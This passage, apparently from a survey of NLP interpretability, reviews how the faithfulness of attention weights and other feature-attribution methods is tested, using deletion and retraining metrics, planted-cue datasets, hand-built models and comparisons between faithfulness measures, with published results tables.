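Hsia and colleagues showed how much a score can depend on a model's behaviour with incomplete texts. They added a detector to a film-review classifier to identify whether a review is complete, has lost its highlighted words, or consists only of them. The system classifies complete reviews as usual, but if the highlighted words are missing, it sets the probability of the original class to zero. This raised comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention and from 0.01 to 0.65 for random highlights, without changing the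 predictions or attention maps for complete reviews. The detector is artificial, but two ordinary classifiers can also give the same predictions for every complete review and different predictions for reviews with missing words.

### Masking words and retraining

Training a model on masked texts is one way to make them familiar to it. A method from computer vision called ROAR (remove and retrain) masks the 10% of each input with the highest importance scores in the training and test data, trains a new model and measures its performance, then repeats this with 20%, 30% and so on. If the scores are faithful, performance should fall faster than with random masking.

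Redundant words can make a faithful explanation look unfaithful in this test. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a classifier may rely on "great", but once that word is masked, a retrained classifier can use "liked" instead. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, therefore recalculate the importance scores with the retrained model before masking the next 10%. If "liked" has become important, it should be masked next.

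The score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, divided by the area between the random curve and the performance with everything masked. A score of 100% means performance drops to its minimum at once, and 0% means the ranking is no better than random. These are the scores for BiLSTM classifiers, in percent. The 95% intervals for attention are based on five seeds.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
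|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 7.6 (0.8 to 15.5) | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Diabetes | 66.5 (53.5 to 73.0) | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| IMDb | 29.8 (26.4 to 34.8) | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 (13.3 to 18.1) | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| SNLI | 36.5 (33.0 to 39.5) | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| bAbI-1 | 66.5 (57.3 to 75.7) | 66.1 | 71.2 | 59.1 |
| bAbI-2 | 75.4 (67.3 to 80.3) | 66.3 | 66.7 | 34.6 |
| bAbI-3 | 77.7 (69.6 to 87.3) | 73.0 | 53.9 | 25.9 |

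Attention did much better than in the 2019 tests, ranking among the best methods on every dataset except SST. It scored high even on Diabetes, although AtteFa rated attention on that dataset among the least faithful. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, so practitioners have to measure it for their own model and task.

Scores for different datasets are not fully comparable, even though they share a scale. The first step masks about two words in an SST sentence but more than 200 in a Diabetes summary, so attention can score well on Diabetes if the decisive words are anywhere among its 200 top-ranked words. Madsen and colleagues also tried masking one token at a time, which changed the scores but not the conclusions.

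Label leakage may give attention an advantage over gradients. The gradient methods explain the correct label, so they might mask "bad" in negative reviews but leave it in positive ones. A retrained model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review, which keeps its performance up and makes the explanation look less faithful. Attention weights are the same whichever label is being explained, so they probably leak less. Leakage could be one reason two gradient methods have negative scores on SNLI.

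Madsen and colleagues say that retraining no longer tests the original model, and that their scores describe an architecture rather than a particular trained model. Hsia and colleagues make the same objection to retraining in general. The difference can be large, as the uniform-weights check showed on IMDb. A hospital could use the test to choose a type of model, but not to find out whether one attention map from its current classifier is faithful. With ten masking steps and five seeds, the test also takes about 50 training runs for each importance measure and dataset.

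*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this problem by training the classifier on partly masked texts from the start. Researchers can then mask words recursively without retraining, so they test the same model that makes the predictions. They can also check at each step whether the masked texts are still in-distribution.

Hase and colleagues had proposed similar training, in which the training data also includes a copy of every text with 50% to 95% of its words removed. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and the choice of replacement for the removed words made almost no difference. Comprehensiveness also fell. On BoolQ, the best set of words found by search scored 0.73 in ordinary BERT models but 0.48 in models with the extra training. Part of the ordinary models' high scores therefore came from their reactions to unfamiliar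 inputs. This is also a problem for normalisation, because the maximum score found by a search may depend on these reactions.

### Controlling how much of the text remains

Some tests avoid a fixed cut-off by removing words at random, with probabilities that depend on their importance scores. One such test, Soft-NS, keeps each word with a probability equal to its score and replaces the embeddings of the other words with zeros. A companion test, Soft-NC, removes each word with that probability instead. Both measure how much the model's output changes, relative to the change when every embedding is zero.

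Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that tests such as Soft-NS favour methods with high average scores. On IMDb with a Llama model, last-layer attention kept an average of 17 words per review, while random scores kept 80. Random scores did better on Soft-NS, at 0.132 compared with 0.052 for attention, but this is little evidence about which words matter because they left the model more text to work with.

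Their solution is to raise every importance score to a power α, chosen so that each method keeps the same expected share of the words. If four words have scores of 0.64, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04, the test keeps 25% of them on average. With α = 0.5, the scores become 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the share rises to 45%. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and calculate the area under the curve. The rescaling never changes the order of the words, but it may have to flatten a sharply peaked attention map considerably, so the test does not score quite the map that a reader would see.

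These are the averages over five datasets, where higher is better:

| Model and ranking | Keeping important words | Removing important words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, attention | 0.493 | 0.768 |
| Llama, random | 0.427 | 0.779 |
| Mistral, attention | 0.461 | 0.507 |
| Mistral, random | 0.365 | 0.499 |

Attention was better than random at identifying words to keep but apparently no better at identifying words to remove, though one dataset, BoolQ, distorts the Llama average for removal. On BoolQ, attention scored 1.574 for removal and random 1.888, while neither exceeded 0.8 on any other dataset. A score above 1 means that removing some of the words changed the output more than removing all of them. Without BoolQ, attention averages 0.57 and random 0.50, and Huang and Chan's own explanation method falls from first place to fourth, behind attention. Controlling how many words remain makes methods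 comparable within a dataset, but an average across datasets still depends on each dataset's score range.

Huang and Chan acknowledge that inputs with zeroed embeddings may still be unnatural. They also found the explanation methods beat random scores only when the expected share was above about half, so the test offers little evidence that any method can identify a small set of decisive words.

### What to hold fixed or report

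*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that studies report the assumptions behind their importance scores, and it proposes a ten-item checklist for doing so. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* covers importance scores in general. For deletion scores from two setups, researchers should hold the following fixed where they can and report them where they can't:

- Score range: the scores of a random ranking and of the best and worst rankings that a search can find, for each model and dataset.
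- Replacement rule: what takes the place of a removed word, whether the model saw such inputs in training, and what it predicts when the whole text is masked.
- Text length: the typical number of words, and how many of them disappear at each step.
- Number of classes: this number and the model's average confidence in its predictions, since both limit how far a probability can fall.
- Seeds: results from several training runs per setup, with intervals, because a single run can't show whether a difference is larger than the usual variation.
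- Accuracy: performance on complete texts, so that readers can tell a poor explanation from a model that has learned very little.

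## What a diagnostic valid across setups would need

Researchers might want a diagnostic that works across setups so that they can compare two scores fairly, reach one conclusion about attention that holds everywhere, or find a rule that predicts when attention weights will be informative. These aims need different evidence.

### Three possible aims

The results since 2019 make a single verdict on attention unrealistic, even with better tests, because such a verdict would require attention to score about the same across datasets, tasks and encoders. A BiLSTM mixes context from other words into each word's representation, so its attention weights are a worse guide to single words than an MLP's. A good diagnostic should detect this difference.

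A more modest aim is calibrated comparison, where scores may differ between setups but a given score should mean the same thing in each. Edin and colleagues attempt this by normalising deletion scores.

With a predictive rule, practitioners could judge whether to expect informative attention weights before running any resource-intensive tests. Wiegreffe and Pinter called for this at the end of their paper, hoping that theorists would find ways to estimate how useful attention is as an explanation "based on dataset and model properties". Later work suggests candidate properties, such as how much the encoder mixes context, text length, how many words carry the evidence, and how much accuracy falls with uniform weights.

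A predictive rule depends on calibrated scores, because researchers must compare outcomes across many setups to learn which properties matter. For example, the best possible AOPC can rise with text length, so a rule fitted to raw AOPC scores might predict that attention is more faithful in long texts when only the scale has changed.

### Five requirements

Researchers first have to state what they think the attention weights show about the model. In the "football is life" example, a weight of 0.80 on "is" correctly shows that the classifier drew mostly on the hidden state at that position, but wrongly suggests that the word "is" mattered. No single score can accurately measure both claims. The MLP diagnostic tests a third claim, that the weights help a different network.

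The diagnostic then needs a floor and a ceiling for that claim, which are the scores of a random explanation and of the best possible explanation in the same setup. Without them, nobody can tell whether a low score is due to the attention weights or to the model and data.

The diagnostic also needs an uncertainty interval across training seeds if the claim is about a type of classifier. In that case, each training run counts as one observation, however many texts are in the test set. If the claim is about one trained classifier, the relevant uncertainty comes from the choice of test texts.

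A score can meet all these conditions and still measure the wrong thing. On natural data, nobody knows for certain which words a classifier used, so researchers have to validate the diagnostic on cases where they do know.

Finally, the diagnostic has to work on setups its designers did not use to develop it. Suppose researchers have attention scores for four datasets and look for a property that puts the datasets in the same order. An unrelated property has a 1 in 24 chance of doing so. If they try 20 unrelated properties, the chance that at least one matches is about 57%. Having thousands of texts per dataset would not lower that chance, because each dataset is still only one data point in the comparison.

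### Planting a cue and altering the labels

One way to know which words a classifier uses is to build a dataset in which only those words predict the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) did this with 12,000 beer reviews in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They gave each review a random label, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A BiLSTM classifier with attention, similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's, reached more than 97% accuracy. It must have used the articles, because nothing else in the reviews predicted the label.

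The labels must be random because, with the original labels, the classifier could have ignored the articles and relied on words such as "delicious". Zhou and colleagues found this flaw in an earlier test with images of dogs and birds. Its designers had given the two animals different backgrounds and assumed that an accurate classifier must be using the background. But a model trained on those images was also accurate when shown only the animals.

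In the general version of the method, each label stays the same with probability r and flips otherwise. With two classes, a classifier that ignores the planted cue has an expected accuracy of at most r or 1 − r, whichever is larger. If r is 0.5 and there are 1,000 test reviews, such a classifier has less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching 55% accuracy.

In the first run, the articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. The researchers also built two harder datasets in which only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all "a" or all "the", chosen at random. The table shows the results for the informative articles over 11 training runs. The last column shows where attention fell between the floor (the articles' share of the words) and the ceiling (100%).

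| Informative articles | Share of words | Mean share of attention | Standard deviation | Distance from floor to ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 | 2.6% |
| First half only | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 | 12.3% |
| Second half only | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 | 8.5% |

The second row shows why the interval over seeds matters. In the first run on that dataset, attention went almost entirely to the informative articles. That run alone would have suggested that attention identifies the cue, but ten more runs did not show the same clear pattern. One run above 90% and ten averaging about 8% would give a mean and standard deviation like those in the table.

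When only the second half was informative, the misleading articles in the first half received about 12.6% of the attention, slightly more than the informative articles in the second half. Zhou and colleagues conclude that attention weights can hardly serve as importance scores for understanding or debugging a model.

The researchers also tested models that first select some of the words and then classify the review from those words alone. On the dataset with informative articles throughout, these models selected the articles almost perfectly in nearly every setting, so the task was feasible.

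The evidence against attention is strong for claims about words but weaker for claims about hidden states, because the BiLSTM could have copied the cue from an article to other positions and attended to it there. Even an MLP could solve the task with equal attention weights, by learning to treat the articles as strong evidence and all other words as no evidence. The articles would then receive only 7.9% of the attention while determining every prediction.

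### Results that do not carry over

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) kept the original data and added 20% more texts with planted shortcuts. In the simplest case, a special token such as "#0" or "#1" determined the label. In a harder version, that token determined the label only if the text also contained a second special token.

They then checked that the models really used the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, models trained with the shortcuts were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data were right half the time. The second result shows that nothing else in those texts revealed the label.

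Bastings and colleagues did not test attention, but their results for other methods show that validating an explanation method in only one setup is risky. The table gives precision, the share of the k top-ranked tokens that belong to the shortcut, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut.

| Method and model | SST-2, one token | SST-2, two tokens | IMDb, one token | IMDb, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
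| Gradient × input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gradient × input, BERT | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Gradient length, LSTM | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Gradient length, BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.87 |

Both methods were excellent at finding one-token shortcuts in the LSTM. But gradient × input found fewer than a third of the same shortcuts in BERT on SST-2, and both methods did much worse when the LSTM's shortcut needed two tokens. A researcher who tested only the first setup would have missed these failures. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but most of these differences are large.

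Precision also doesn't measure how far down the ranking the missing tokens are. On a dataset of toxic comments, two ways of summarising the LSTM's gradients had similar precision (0.56 and 0.60) for a shortcut that depended on the order of two tokens. But to find both tokens, a developer would have to read an average of 13 words down the ranking with one method and 21 with the other.

### Models built by hand

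A trained model may have learned something other than what its designers intended. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem in its tests on tables of numbers by setting the network's parameters directly. The paper compares these tests to unit tests in software, each of which checks one small piece of behaviour. In one test, a feature cancels the effect of another feature. In a second, a value of zero matters, as a heart rate of zero would for a medical prediction.

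The three-word classifier works in much the same way, because we chose the evidence for each word. But such models are far simpler than trained ones. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data simplify real situations and that their set of tests is not exhaustive. An explanation method may therefore pass a unit test and still fail on a trained classifier, although failing the test does show a definite fault in the method.

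### Testing the faithfulness measures themselves

Known answers can also show whether a faithfulness measure works. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, defined the diagnosticity of a measure F as the probability that it ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher:

D(F) = P(F ranks u above v | u is more faithful than v)

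To estimate this, researchers need pairs of explanations whose correct order they already know. Chan and colleagues call this a paradox, because disagreement about which explanations are faithful is the reason the measures exist. To get around it, they paired explanations from established methods, such as LIME and Integrated Gradients, with random importance scores. They assumed that the established method's explanation was very likely the more faithful of the two, and proved that the error in the estimate is at most the probability that a pair is ordered wrongly.

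The table gives diagnosticity in percent, based on 8,000 pairs for each model and dataset. CNN here means a convolutional network.

| Measure | BERT, SST | BERT, IMDb | BERT, AG News | CNN, SST | CNN, IMDb | CNN, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 75.4 | 80.4 | 74.2 | 71.4 | 73.5 | 81.7 |
| Sufficiency | 71.0 | 79.3 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 75.9 | 78.0 |
| Share of words removed before the decision changes | 65.2 | 72.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 70.7 | 57.6 |
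| Whether removing the top word changes the decision | 14.8 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 17.3 | 9.3 | 4.8 |

The last row probably looks worse than guessing because most of its failures are ties. Removing one word rarely changes a decision, so both explanations usually score zero, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The measure is uninformative for most texts but not necessarily misleading.

Comprehensiveness may have had an advantage, because one of the established methods scores each word by how much the probability falls when that word is removed, which is very close to what comprehensiveness measures. The comparison with random scores is also an easy test, since a measure could pass it every time and still fail to identify the more faithful of two serious methods. The study did not include attention among its methods.

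Diagnosticity itself depends on the setup. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) found that, for all four measures it compared, diagnosticity varied more between tasks than between explanation methods. A measure that works well on one task therefore needs to be checked again on each new task.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, found even larger differences for explanations written by language models. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that the capital of France is Berlin in the first copy and London in the second. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that mentions Berlin is faithful only to the first.

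One measure replaces the model's written reasoning with dots and records how much the prediction changes. On the same fact-checking task, it ranked the faithful explanation higher 82% of the time for a Qwen model and 28% for a Gemma model. The most consistent measure rewords the reasoning and checks whether the prediction stays the same. It scored above 50% for both models on all four tasks, but only by 1 to 11 points, and three of its eight results were not significantly better than chance.

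Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether their changes to the models had worked. If a change had added a new fact to a model, the explanation matching that fact should be more predictable to the model than the other explanation. On an analogy task, this was true less than half the time, so the "known" answers for that task were doubtful.

### Do planted cues resemble natural ones?

Some natural cues resemble planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite studies in which film-review classifiers largely ignored the text of a review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". But the special tokens they plant are absent from ordinary text, appear at random positions and always indicate the right label, whereas natural evidence is usually less reliable and more redundant.

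Tests with planted cues also cover only the cues that highlighted words can reveal. Bastings and colleagues left out cues such as grammatical patterns or the overlap between two sentences, because a reader could hardly recognise these from a few highlighted words. An explanation method may therefore pass all these tests and still miss an important kind of error.

Even if attention fails on an obvious planted cue, it may not fail on natural data. The articles in the beer reviews made up 7.9% of the words, so the classifier had little need to concentrate its attention on them. In a hospital summary with one decisive word among 1,858, a large weight on that word is much more useful to the classifier. This may be partly why attention did well on Diabetes in the retraining test of Madsen and colleagues.

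Researchers can make planted cues more realistic by varying how often they occur, how reliable they are and how much other evidence the text contains. Amini and Kosseim varied the number of informative words when they checked AtteFa, but the rest of each text was a single repeated word. Zhou and colleagues suggest using generative models to produce more natural cues.

They also tried leaving the original labels partly informative, so that both a planted cue and the natural evidence could help predict the label. This makes it less clear how much importance the cue should receive, so they used the Shapley value, the game-theory rule behind SHAP, to set a minimum. For a classifier with perfect accuracy, the cue's share should be at least 1.5 − r, where r is the fraction of labels that stay the same. If 80% stay the same, the cue should get at least 70% of the importance. They tested this only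 on images, where many importance maps gave the cue less than the minimum. The minimum also depends on accepting the Shapley value as the right definition of importance.

### The case against a single measure

Even a well-validated measure can be wrong for some purposes. Shanklin and colleagues divide a faithfulness measure into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which changes in the output indicate a better explanation, and how to combine the results. For comprehensiveness, the altered input is the text without the highlighted words, a larger fall in probability is better, and researchers often average the results over several numbers of highlighted words.

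They describe eight published measures in these terms. Some give an explanation a higher score when its importance values predict how the output will change. Others give a higher score when removing the highlighted text lowers the output, or when the highlighted text is enough to preserve it.

A small example shows how these can conflict. Suppose a classifier reads "not good, slow" and gives these probabilities for "negative":

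| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| not good, slow | 0.90 |
| slow | 0.70 |
| not | 0.60 |
| not good | 0.80 |
| good, slow | 0.45 |

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite rankings of the same two attention maps. In a text where "not" negates "good", one map highlights "slow" and the other highlights "not". The "slow" map has better sufficiency (0.20 versus 0.30, where lower is better), but the "not" map has better comprehensiveness (0.45 versus 0.10, where higher is better). Both results make sense, because "slow" is stronger evidence by itself, while removing "not" turns "good" into praise.

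Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen even in a model where adding a feature never lowers the score, so they don't depend on negation. Their example has four features, a total score of 20 and three explanations, here called A, B and C. It includes a third measure, infidelity, which is the average squared error in predicting changes in the output from importance scores.

| Explanation | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
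|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure has a different winner. The importance scores in A exactly equal the effects of removing each feature alone, but A comes last on the other two measures.

The same thing happens with trained models. For the sentence "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well", Chan and colleagues compared four explanations of a convolutional network's prediction. LIME ranked first when they counted how many words they had to remove to change the decision, but last on sufficiency. Scoring words by removing them one at a time ranked last on the word count and first on sufficiency.

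Shanklin and colleagues argue that measurement error does not explain these conflicts. The measures are all based on the idea that an explanation should accurately reflect the model's behaviour, but highlighting a word has no precise meaning. A reader can take it to mean that the word was necessary for the prediction or that it was sufficient. Anyone choosing between these readings has to justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

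Their main example is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must state the principal reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A method that splits joint effects equally gives the first two factors 2 points each, so a notice with two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. But correcting either unnamed factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named one. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

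Splitting the effect could still be right, since it avoids counting the same 4 points twice. Scoring each factor by the effect of correcting it alone can also fail. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both score zero.

The framework covers only tests that change a fixed model's input, so it excludes retraining and, presumably, erasing attention weights. But tests outside it involve similar choices. In the shuffling test on the three-word classifier, for example, one shuffle in three reversed the decision but the median change in the output was small, so the result depended on how the researchers combined the changes.

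### Comparing scores once the purpose is clear

These reversals mean that no single measure can serve every purpose, but one measure could still work across setups for a single purpose. Shanklin and colleagues themselves hold that the question of faithfulness has a definite answer once researchers fix the three choices.

A developer looking for simple shortcuts, for instance, can reasonably use the precision measure from Bastings and colleagues. On the two-token IMDb shortcuts, the gradient-length method scored 0.87 for BERT and 0.50 for the LSTM. These scores are comparable because the texts, the planted tokens and the best possible score are the same for both models. Scores from different datasets are harder to compare because precision depends on text length. With a one-token shortcut, a random ranking would have a precision of about 0.05 on a 20-token sentence and about 0.005 on a 200-token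 review.

The purpose may not determine every choice, however. In the lending example, Shanklin and colleagues find good reasons to compare a rejected applicant with someone close to the approval threshold, but no clear rule for dividing joint effects. When two measures remain defensible, researchers can report both and conclude that attention is more faithful in one setup than in another only if the measures agree.

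In *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (2020), Atanasova and co-authors similarly scored explanation methods on several properties separately. These included faithfulness, agreement with human annotations, how well the importance scores indicate the model's confidence, and whether explanations are similar when models or texts are similar. Separate scores let a developer give more weight to faithfulness and less to human agreement.
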